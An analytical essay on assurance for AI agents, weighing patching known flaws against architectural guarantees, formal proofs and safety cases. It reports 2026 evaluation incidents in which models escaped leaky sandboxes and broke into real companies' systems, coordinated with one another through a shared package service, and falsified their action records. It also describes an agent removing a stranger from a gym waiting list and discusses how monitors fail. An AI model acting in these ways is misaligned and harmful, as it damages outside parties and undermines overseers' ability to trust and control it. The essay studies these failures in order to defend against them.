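The rule about volunteers concerns information flow. If the agent sends a volunteer the single word "yes", the gate cannot determine whether the agent would have sent "no" about a smaller gift. The gate can enforce a stricter rule, such as allowing no messages to volunteers once the agent has opened a gift record, but this also blocks harmless messages. CaMeL's tags involve a similar compromise.

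Basin (2012) refined Schneider's result by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. Monitors that can add their own actions as well as block the program's can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

Two monitors working together enforce both of their rules, so the charity could write and verify its rule about addresses separately from its rule about records. But a monitor that blocked everything would also satisfy both rules, so a proof of safety doesn't show that the agent can still do its job.

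Like Anderson, Schneider required a monitor that is tamper-proof and sees every relevant step. He warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep", and that the definition of "send" must cover them all. Moon and Varshney's theorem and McCann's coinciding boundaries, which came twenty-six years later, also depend on a complete list of these ways.

### Contracts between layers

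Fixed rules about requests are not enough in some places where agents act. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that visits care home residents, and propose three layers of checks. A user layer compares the robot's plan with its instructions and the home's policies. An operational layer checks whether the robot is certified to work in the current conditions, and cancels a visit if a clinical procedure is under way in the room. A functional layer controls the robot's movements, such as the force of its arm. They argue that no single layer can do all of this, because the necessary information becomes available at different times.

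Each layer has a contract. If its assumption holds, its guarantee holds with some probability, and that guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the chance that all of them hold is at least

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2.

With 0.99 for each layer, this gives 0.97, whether or not the layers fail independently.

A second formula in the paper adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together, and wrongly presents the result as another lower bound. If one shared language model makes all three layers fail together 1% of the time, and they never fail otherwise, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 = 1, but the true probability of safety is 0.99. The exact calculation also subtracts the probability that all three fail at once.

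These contracts can cover judgements that no exact rule could express, but the evidence for them is weaker. Someone has to estimate the probabilities by observing the agent, and Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that standard statistical methods do not fit, because each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones. Replacing the language model also requires new estimates, whereas the charity's proof about addresses would remain valid.

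### What does a proof cost?

For decades, the main objection to formal proof was the amount of work it required. Klein (2009) reports that proving the seL4 kernel correct took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. About nine of those person-years went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. The proof ran to 200,000 lines, or roughly 23 for each line of C. Later changes could also take a lot of work, and one new feature that affected less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to verify.

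AI has greatly reduced the labour of formal verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs show the tested programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on every input under 64 megabytes. The project therefore adapted a method for finding individual flaws to rule out a whole class of them. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

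The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification describes. Claude's proofs show that a library never crashes, but the library could still give a wrong answer to every input. The proofs also assume a model of RISC-V, a processor design much less common in everyday computers than x86. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof, produced by experts with the help of AI models, that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux. The proof applies to the compiled program, so engineers who verified the charity's gate this way could take the compiler off the list of things they have to trust.

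The AI that writes a proof does not have to be trustworthy. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because a small proof checker will reject any invalid proof and make the model try again. In principle, the charity could even let the model write the proof about the gate that restrains it, as long as someone else checked the statement being proved.

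Checking that statement is now the harder part. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code product at Anthropic. He had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal description of a toolkit for building agents, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who write for a verification company, consider this a good way to find bugs, but they add that it does not show the toolkit is correct, because a proof covers only its own model and specification.

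Klein accepted that, as a cynic might say, such a proof shows only that a program has the same bugs as its specification, but he replied that seL4's specification is about a third as long as the code and much easier to reason about. The charity's rule about addresses is shorter still, and a trustee with no technical training could read it. The list of effects is harder to review. If someone gives the agent a web browser, an AI may be able to redo the proof quickly, but the new proof will cover the browser only if web requests are on that list.

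## Where do architectural guarantees fall short?

The proof about the charity's policy gate is useful only if the agent cannot bypass the gate. In 2026, several AI companies discovered that the boundary around a test had been missing or had failed, and that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Even a working boundary can permit a harmful action, and people may loosen a boundary that gets in their way.

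### A boundary that nobody had checked

Before releasing a new model, AI companies test how well it can hack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The testers turn off some of the model's usual safeguards to measure its full ability, and they often rely on isolation from the internet to keep the hacking inside the exercise.

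Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models did not have to escape the test environment, because it was connected to the internet, although they had been told they had no access. The environment belonged to an outside evaluator, Irregular. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the connection until the review.

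*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, also during tests that Irregular ran. In one case, Gemini guessed passwords until one worked. In the other two, it used credentials it had found in a public repository. The fictional target had the same name as a real company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its staff normally check such names but had missed a little-known website.

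The models behaved differently when they met evidence that their targets were real:

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a company with the fictional target's name | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Concluded that the internet was simulated |
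| Anthropic research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |
| Gemini (three cases) | Entered three companies' systems | Stopped each time, according to Google |

Mythos 5 first wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then treated the computers' date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged.

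Fixing known flaws would not have prevented these break-ins, because no one had listed the open connection as a flaw. Finding it by watching the models would have been slow. Break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, so a team would need roughly 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Trying to load a public web page from inside the environment would probably have revealed the connection at once.

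A separate network control that blocked outgoing traffic by default would probably have stopped all of the break-ins, because the mistake in the environment's settings would then have had no effect outside it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. Its new guidance asks evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a model is told it has no access when it does, it has a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

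*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the Anthropic and Google cases with a more serious one at OpenAI and draws a similar lesson, that "No internet access" counts as a control only after someone has measured it. Raftari also notes that Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in sessions its first review had left out. A clean audit therefore needs evidence that it covered every session.

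Defenders of architectural assurance can rightly reply that these were failures to build the architecture, which are not evidence against the idea. But an organisation that relies on a design usually has only the drawing and someone's word that the system matches it. The charity's drawing would be wrong, for example, if the company hosting the agent had left the machine connected to the web. The charity could check by trying to send harmless test data out of the machine by every route its engineers can think of, and repeating the test after each update.

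### A boundary that agents defeated

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes hacking tests in which agents ran in sandboxes meant to cut them off from the internet and from one another. However, the agents all used the same internal service to get software packages. From May 2026, agents used it to leave messages for one another, and they later misused it to reach the internet. In July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

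The weeks before the break-in offer an approximate test of closing known vulnerabilities. On 5 July, after the overloaded service had failed, OpenAI's security team took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The team then blocked the route it knew about and restricted the requests that agents could make. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again through previously unknown flaws. The repair included some design changes as well as patches, but left the shared service in place.

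Installing updates promptly might still have limited the damage by blocking one later step. According to OpenAI's technical report, that step, on 19 July, used a publicly listed flaw in the operating system. The agents had already broken into Hugging Face by then.

The same report provides some evidence that independent boundaries help. One agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, but OpenAI's separate network controls still blocked its direct attempt to reach the internet. It got out only through the shared service. A network boundary that did not depend on that service would probably have held for longer, though nobody knows how long agents this persistent would have taken to find a flaw in it.

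Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, organisations that study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

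A simple calculation shows why the connection between agents mattered so much. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, independently of the others (an invented figure). If the agents can't communicate, 1.2 of them get out on average. If they share everything they find, one discovery is enough for all of them. The chance of at least one discovery is

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 0.70,

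so the average number that get out is 0.70 × 1,200, or about 840. A safety analysis that considered one run at a time would have missed this path, because it runs between agents.

OpenAI warns in its technical report that agents can combine weaknesses into an attack that someone assessing each weakness separately would not see. This is a problem for any team that ranks known flaws by severity and leaves the minor ones for later. OpenAI has since removed a shared service from the test environment. It says its new controls should ensure that compromising one workload or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

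OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods with hindsight during the investigation. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them. A security tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises these missed warnings and the gaps in monitoring and governance behind them.

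### Harm in permitted actions

A gate that checks who receives a message and whose data it contains cannot detect whether the message is false or manipulative. Suppose the charity's agent tells a donor that her gift qualifies for tax relief when it does not, or presses a recently widowed man to leave the charity his house. Each message goes to the right person and reveals nobody else's data, so the gate lets it through.

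*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that many of the most consequential AI failures are quiet ones like these, which look like ordinary work and weaken the checks that would otherwise have caught them. A volunteer who has read 200 good replies from the agent may stop reading closely, and serious errors may be too rare to make her careful again. Kasneci and Kasneci use "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance is justified. They also describe "legitimacy laundering", in which a system makes a conclusion look authoritative by citing documents that don't support it. Their article cites studies in which people accepted incorrect AI recommendations, but it does not estimate how common these failures are in practice.

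An agent can also pass off poor work as good without breaking any access rule. OpenAI reports that most of the cheating it sees in training consists of simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website or in a program's version history. Many shortcuts are what a user would want, so it is hard to define which ones to forbid. At the charity, an agent that has to check 500 donor records might read 50 and report that all 500 are correct. The gate would not stop this, because the agent broke no access rule. However, the database's own log, kept independently of the agent, would show only 50 lookups and could expose the false report.

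In other cases, the gate works correctly but the rule it enforces is wrong. Suppose a donor has left a violent husband who still reads the email account the charity has on file for her. When she writes to give the charity her new home address, the gate lets the agent send a confirmation to that account, which reveals to her husband where she lives.

Fixing known vulnerabilities often works better for such harms. Once a donor complains about the tax advice, the charity can correct the agent's instructions and add the case to its tests. A second gate with the same rules would pass the same letters. A different kind of safeguard, such as a person or another model reading each draft, could catch some of them, but there is no guarantee it would catch them all.

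Architecture can still limit the harm an agent can do. The charity could let the agent send only receipts whose wording staff had approved, and save everything else as a draft for a person to finish. It could also limit the agent to one message for each incoming email, so that a false claim about tax would reach one donor at a time instead of 10,000 at once. Kasneci and Kasneci keep outside boundaries in their own proposals. They recommend that the model only propose actions, with people confirming medium-risk ones and independent verification required for high-risk ones. Each restriction makes the agent less useful, so the charity would be under pressure to relax it.

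### Who can loosen the boundary?

OpenAI's shared service was a concession of this kind, because some tests required agents to install software or browse the web. According to the technical report, the controls "balanced security and utility" given OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time. That balance was out of date once the models could find new flaws themselves.

Irregular makes a similar case for allowing internet access in some tests. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could help them do. This argument has merit, but allowing access removes the main protection for outsiders. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately included internet access. Irregular also works under time pressure, since it typically has 48 to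 72 hours to complete its evaluations.

Agents may also weaken safeguards themselves. Many of the OpenAI agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions, and they looked for ways to falsify that record. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the records they evaluated. Agents later gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers. A monitor that relied on those records, or a stop switch that ran on those computers, would not have been independent of the agents.

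Raftari proposes a check that allows an action *a* only if four conditions hold:

Allow(*a*) = [action in scope] × [resource on the approved list] × [risk below the limit] × [authorisation still valid].

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a single 0 blocks the action. The last condition makes permission expire, so if the charity opened its gate to a printing company for one mailing, the exception would lapse unless someone renewed it. Raftari also wants the controls, the logs and the stop switch to run on systems the agent cannot reach.

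Raftari separately proposes measuring assurance by scoring each part of the boundary from 0 to 1, then taking either the lowest score or, if failures are roughly independent, the product of all the scores. With six parts at 0.9, the lowest score is 0.9 and the product is 0.53. The product is appropriate if each part guards a different way out, because all six then have to hold. If all six guard the same way out and fail independently, only one has to hold, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.1^6, or 0.999999. Anyone using such a score therefore has to know how the parts are connected. Raftari has not yet tested the framework.

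Fixing known flaws does little about a loosened boundary, because the people who loosened it consider that a reasonable decision, not a flaw. Separation of privilege helps, because an impatient office manager who can relax the gate still needs a trustee to change the database permissions.

### A failure of security or of alignment?

Researchers disagree about whether the incidents were mainly failures of security (weak boundaries) or of alignment (models disposed to do things their developers did not want).

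Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground but consider the break-in at Hugging Face primarily a security problem. They argue that known methods of AI control, which limit what an agent can do whatever its dispositions, would have prevented it. They expect additional spending on control to do more good than additional spending on alignment. However, they do not consider control a solved problem, and call for research, usable tools, organisational changes and legal liability for what companies' agents do.

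OpenAI's account gives Kapoor and Narayanan considerable support. The company protects its products with instructions, automatic reviews and monitors that it had not applied to these tests. When it later recreated the conditions, it found that using ChatGPT's instructions and agent framework reduced the models' tendency to attack the infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. If companies skip controls they already have, the existence of a good method is weak evidence that they will use it when it is needed.

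The alignment reading starts with the finding by Wijk and colleagues that agents joined the attack even though their reasoning described it as unethical and outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly took part. OpenAI attributes much of this behaviour to impossible tasks. The test's 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Training had also rewarded some earlier cheating. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

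In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. But in August it named two alignment problems alongside the security failure. These were motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Google did not consider its own case misalignment and called it "mistaken identity", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026).

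To test the cause, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model then tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems, whereas it had misbehaved less before this training. This is good evidence that flawed training can produce the disposition, though Anthropic made the training bad on purpose.

The two readings are compatible, because alignment affects how often agents try to cross a boundary and security affects how often they succeed. The main disagreement is about the future. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to an essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, disputes that control without alignment is enough to mitigate the risk. Irregular, which has an interest in showing that such tests can be safe, believes better use of existing safeguards could currently prevent most incidents like its own, but says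 this may not be true of stronger models.

### Secure but not safe

A different criticism is that these boundaries, even if they hold, establish the wrong thing. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, examines the safety frameworks in which AI companies set limits on their own models, and argues that they provide security rather than safety. Singhal distinguishes the two in three ways:

- Safety depends on how much risk society will tolerate, while security depends on a policy that the system's owner writes.
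- Safety concerns the whole system, including its users, while security often concerns the boundary around one component.
- Safety work can stop when the remaining risk is tolerable, at least until conditions change. Security work against an adversary who adapts has no such stopping point.

By this standard, a company can keep its model within every limit it has set without showing that the deployed system is safe. The company also decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. Singhal compares this to a gun in a locked safe. The gun is secure, but whether people get shot also depends on laws, training and the conduct of gun owners.

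The incidents fit part of this argument. The organisations that the models broke into had no say in how risky the tests should be. The charity's trustees wrote the gate's rules without consulting the donors. The woman whose husband reads her email would have objected to the rule about stored addresses.

Singhal accepts that restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can lower real risk, and objects only to treating that restriction as proof of safety. The argument is therefore strongest against limits around the model alone. It is weaker against an architecture that engineers derive from an analysis of possible harms, as Leveson's methods require, because that analysis includes users and bystanders. Singhal also cites Perrow's objection to added safeguards, but that objection is weak against removing a connection, which is how OpenAI dealt with its shared service.

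### Will better models make outside boundaries unnecessary?

If models become reliable enough, developers might prefer to trust a model's judgement and avoid the overhead of gates and sandboxes. Some evidence supports this hope. Of Anthropic's three models, only the newest stopped when it found that its target was real, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time in Vaid's experiments on cheating. A well-disposed model would also help where a gate cannot, for example by declining to press the widower for his house.

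In *From Craft to Constitution*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue that better models will not remove the need for outside control. They compare a language model to a probabilistic processor and propose governing it with a separate, deterministic program, much like the charity's policy gate. When an agent follows rules only through its own judgement, they say, an attacker can subvert that judgement and nothing in the architecture guarantees compliance. The separate program would also stay in place when a developer replaced the model. The paper is a proposal, supported by argument rather than measurements.

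Anthropic's evidence is also limited. Its three incidents involved different tasks and were not a controlled comparison, as the company points out. The newest model scanned thousands of real targets and broke into one before it stopped, and Gemini stopped only after it had gained access. Stopping at that point limits the damage, but the model has already entered someone else's system without permission.

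Better models may also be more dangerous when they do misbehave. The rate of break-ins is the rate of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a new model makes a hundredth as many attempts as its predecessor, but its greater skill raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 10%, the number of break-ins stays the same. A developer who removed the sandbox because the model had become better behaved would raise the chance of success further.

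A well-disposed model also needs accurate information to avoid causing harm. Anthropic observes that whether a model's action is aligned or harmful can depend on how the model understands its situation, and the instructions given to Anthropic's models were false. Making a model better behaved would not by itself correct a false belief about its situation. A working block on outgoing traffic would have stopped the break-ins whether or not the model believed it was in a simulation.

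## How does a safety case use each kind of evidence?

The charity's trustees want a reason to believe that the agent is safe enough before they let it answer real email. Their engineers have a list of fixed weaknesses, a diagram of the system, a proof about the policy gate and the results of 10,000 tests. None of these is enough on its own. A safety case combines them into an argument that someone outside the team can follow and challenge.

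### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case begins with a top claim about a particular system in a particular setting, such as "this agent, used in this office, is acceptably unlikely to give donor records to an outsider". Nobody can check such a claim directly, so engineers keep dividing it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for a test result, a proof or other evidence to support it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as the rule that connects evidence to a claim. For example, the evidence might be a log of 10,000 test emails without a leak, and the claim might be "the agent rarely leaks records". The argument must then include reasons to think the test emails resemble the ones strangers will send, and that resemblance is harder to support than the count.

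Engineers usually draw a safety case as a diagram in one of two notations. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the London consultancy Adelard, has a symbol for each of its three elements. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s. In GSN, claims are "goals", arguments are "strategies" and evidence is a "solution", with further symbols for context and assumptions.

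A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. It may show that a claim is false, as when a tester finds an email that makes the agent leak. It may discredit the evidence, for instance if the test log came from an earlier version of the model. Or it may show that accurate evidence doesn't support the claim, for instance because the test emails were unlike real ones. Engineers can answer a defeater with new evidence, address it by changing the system, or record it as a remaining doubt.

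Anthropic had to answer a defeater in 2026, after it emerged that its first search for break-ins by Claude models had missed a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a second search, of about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is a good answer to the original defeater, but it leaves a smaller one, because a Claude model may share blind spots with the models it reviews.

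People arguing that a system is safe can easily overlook defeaters. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review concluded that the safety case should have exposed the design flaws behind the fire. Those responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work largely as paperwork.

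Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for defeaters central to writing a safety case. The writers build the argument from a few standard kinds of step, such as dividing a claim into parts or replacing a vague claim with a precise one, and must justify each step. They then look for defeaters until they can find none that would change the decision. Some doubts may remain, but the writers must record them and show that the risk is tolerable.

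### How much confidence does the charity need?

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that a system's purpose determines how dependable it has to be. Once engineers know the purpose, they can identify the harms the system could cause and estimate how serious each would be. A general score for the model can't show how dependable the system has to be, because the same model might write receipts for a charity or dosage instructions for a pharmacy.

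Suppose the trustees could tolerate a leak of one donor's record once in 10 years, and a leak of the whole database once in 1,000 years. At 36,500 emails a year, those limits are one leak in 365,000 emails and one in 36.5 million. By the rule of three, the charity would need about 1.1 million tests without a leak to support the first limit, and about 110 million to support the second.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend treating the AI as an untrusted black box and checking it from outside while it runs. As AI takes over more of a system's work, they see developers trying instead to make the model itself trustworthy through training or instructions. They expect those efforts to stay imperfect because a language model has a huge number of defects, each of them rare.

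However, a guard needs something definite to check, and Bloomfield and Rushby list correspondence among the tasks for which correctness is hard to specify. They accept that some guards will have to use AI, preferably AI that differs from the model being checked. Although the charity can't specify exactly what makes a good letter, it can specify its most serious harms, such as a record going to the wrong address, so the guards against those harms don't need AI.

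### A case from closed vulnerabilities

The two cases that follow have the same top claim: used in the charity's office with its present tools, the agent will stay within the trustees' limits for single records and for the database. A team that relies on closing known vulnerabilities might support it like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Testers looked for every known type of weakness | A test plan matched to the OWASP list |
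| Developers fixed every weakness that testers found | For each attack, a record of its success before the fix and its failure afterwards |
| The fixes did not create new weaknesses | A rerun of every attack, and of ordinary work, on the current version |
| The weaknesses that remain are too rare to break the limits | 10,000 clean test emails, and fewer discoveries in each round of testing |

The team can make the first three rows very strong, but the top claim depends on the last row. Ten thousand emails without a leak are compatible with about 11 leaks a year, about 110 times the trustees' limit for single records. The testers may be making fewer discoveries only because they have run out of ideas.

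The argument implicitly assumes that attackers will try only what the testers tried. Its strongest defeater is an unlisted flaw, and the team has to expect one because contestants in Gray Swan's public contest got at least one attack past every model. More testing makes the flaw harder to find but doesn't show that it is gone. The evidence therefore supports a claim about the listed attacks, which is useful to the trustees but narrower than what they asked about.

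### A case from architecture

A team that relies on architectural assurance would divide the same top claim differently:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The drawing shows every path from the database to the outside world | An inventory of tools, accounts and network rules, and attempts to send test data out by other routes |
| Every path crosses a limit that the model cannot change | Database permissions, and a gate on a separate machine |
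| The gate refuses every forbidden request | A computer-checked proof and a review of the rules |
| The rest of the trusted base works correctly | Installed updates, and a staff list that two employees check |
| No permitted sequence of messages amounts to a leak | An analysis of possible harms, made with staff and donors |

An unlisted flaw in the model does not defeat this case, because none of its sub-claims is about how the model behaves. The case depends on the unstated assumption that the running system matches the drawing, and the strongest defeater is a path that the drawing omits.

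Such paths appear in ordinary use as well as in hacking tests. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian who asked his personal agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. When the user objected, the agent could not restore that person's place. The gym's normal interface didn't offer that action, so a drawing based on the interface would have left it out.

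A safeguard can also be missing from a path that the system's owners use every day. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block help with biological weapons, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they did not run on contractors' conversations with its models between May 2025 and April 2026. More accurate classifiers would have made no difference to those conversations.

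A little probability shows where the architectural team should spend its effort. Let *S* mean that the safety argument is sound and *L* that a leak happens within a year. Then

P(*L*) ≤ P(*L* | *S*) + P(not *S*).

Suppose the gate and the permissions would keep the chance of a leak to 1 in 100,000 a year if the argument is sound, but the engineers think there is a 5% chance that the drawing is missing a path. The upper bound on the yearly chance of a leak is then 5.001%. Making the gate ten times better lowers the bound to 5.0001%, while halving the doubt about the drawing lowers it to 2.501%. If the safety case rests on closed vulnerabilities, the bound is close to 100% and gives almost no assurance, because the team already expects an unlisted flaw and P(not *S*) is close to 1.

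The doubt about the drawing is also easier to reduce, because a computer has a limited number of ways to send data out, while an attacker can reword an email endlessly. The charity can block all of those ways by default. The sub-claim that the drawing shows every path then becomes "this machine can connect only to the mail server and the database", which an engineer can check by reading the network rules and attempting a few connections. This check doesn't cover paths beyond those two servers. For example, a former employee might have set the mail server to copy every outgoing message to a private account.

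### Limits in the design and limits in the model

Lee and colleagues include constraint-based and capability-based claims among the types they find in AI safety cases. The difference matters because both can be worded as "the agent cannot do this". A constraint-based claim relies on a limit that engineers have imposed, such as when the charity's agent cannot read bank details because its database account lacks permission. A capability-based claim relies on a limit they assume the model has, such as being too poor a hacker to break into the machine that runs the gate.

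Engineers can support a limit in the design with the kinds of evidence that Lee and colleagues associate with traditional safety cases, such as design verification and formal proof. For example, the charity could inspect the account's permissions and have someone try to read the bank details. A limit in the model is harder to support, because developers discover what a model can do only after training it. They have to give it tasks and see whether it fails. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers asked in the wrong way, or that the model deliberately underperformed.

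Model updates also affect the two kinds of evidence differently. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on another company's model, and that the application's owner has no control over updates to it. If the charity's supplier updated its model, the database permissions would stay the same, but the tests of hacking ability would have been run on a model the charity no longer used.

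Lee and colleagues expect their categories to overlap, and a sandbox is an example. The claim that an agent cannot leave the sandbox depends on the sandbox's design, but if the sandbox has flaws that a skilled attacker could find, the claim also assumes that the model lacks that skill. OpenAI's isolated test environment relied on such an assumption, which failed once the agents could find new flaws in the shared package service. A proof of the sandbox's security reduces the need for this assumption more than a clean test record does.

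### Combining the evidence

The charity can make different cases for different harms, relying on architecture where a mistake would be severe and the rule is exact, and on searching for weaknesses where no exact rule exists.

| Harm | Main ground for confidence | How the charity tests it | Strongest remaining defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole database leaks | The agent's credential opens one record per task | A test program requests every record | A flaw in the database software |
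| Bank details leak | The agent's account cannot read them | The program requests bank details | Someone widens the account's permissions |
| One donor's record goes to a stranger | The policy gate | The program requests messages to unapproved addresses | A wrong address on file |
| A donor gets false advice | Corrected instructions and staff review | Testers replay past complaints and invent new cases | A new kind of error that the reviewer misses |

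For the first three rows, the engineers test whether the boundary exists and holds, whereas in the case from closed vulnerabilities they tested to estimate how often the model misbehaves. They replace the model with a short program that makes every type of forbidden request, much as DARPA gave its red team control of the helicopter's camera partition. The charity can repeat this test in minutes after every update.

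The search for known vulnerabilities should then concentrate on the trusted base, which here is the database, the mail server, the operating system and the gate. Routine patching works well there because each flaw has a definite location and suppliers publish most of the fixes. A flaw that lets a stranger log in to the database is more urgent than a new trick that makes the model follow a stranger's instructions. The database flaw immediately invalidates the safety case, so the charity should fix it the same day. The trick only increases the number of forbidden requests, which the gate refuses anyway.

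The engineers should also write down which changes would invalidate the safety case. If they add a tool, change a permission or switch to a different mail server, they need to recheck the first three rows. If they switch to a new model, they need to recheck only the last row, provided that none of the limits in the rows above it depends on the model's lack of skill.

### How AI companies argue now

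Buhl, Sett and colleagues proposed in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that developers of the most capable models adopt safety cases, a practice from aviation and nuclear power. Several developers now publish something close to a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by misusing their access inside an organisation, for example by sabotaging safety research. The argument has eight numbered claims, many with their own sub-claims and evidence.

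Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine Anthropic's oversight without being noticed. Claims 2 to 4 are that severe misalignment is unlikely or would do little expected harm. Claims 5 and 6 concern safeguards such as monitoring, sandboxes and code review. Anthropic considers these "likely" to mitigate misalignment that is known or appears only in some contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to mitigate misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. Claims 7 and 8 are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that nobody is likely to have engineered misalignment on purpose.

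Much of this depends on Claim 1. Anthropic treats the absence of observed sabotage as evidence that its models are not disposed to it, but this inference works only if Anthropic would have noticed sabotage. If a model could hide its actions, the argument would have a common-cause failure, because both the evidence about the model's disposition and the monitoring would be in doubt.

METR, the evaluation organisation whose staff also investigated the OpenAI incident, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought, like Anthropic, that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".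 They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

The reviewers were therefore confident mainly because they believed the models could not yet do enough damage, rather than because of fixed vulnerabilities or the system's architecture.

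### Why an argument from limited capability expires

An argument of this kind has two parts: causing the harm takes a certain level of skill, and the model is below that level. Suppose a model's skill, measured by the length of task it can complete, doubles every *d* months, and the harm requires a task *k* times as long as the model can manage today. The argument then lasts for

*d* log₂ *k* months.

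If *k* is 8 and skill doubles every six months, the company has 18 months. If skill doubles twice as fast, it has nine. After that, the case has lost its main support, even if the safeguards are as good as they were at the start.

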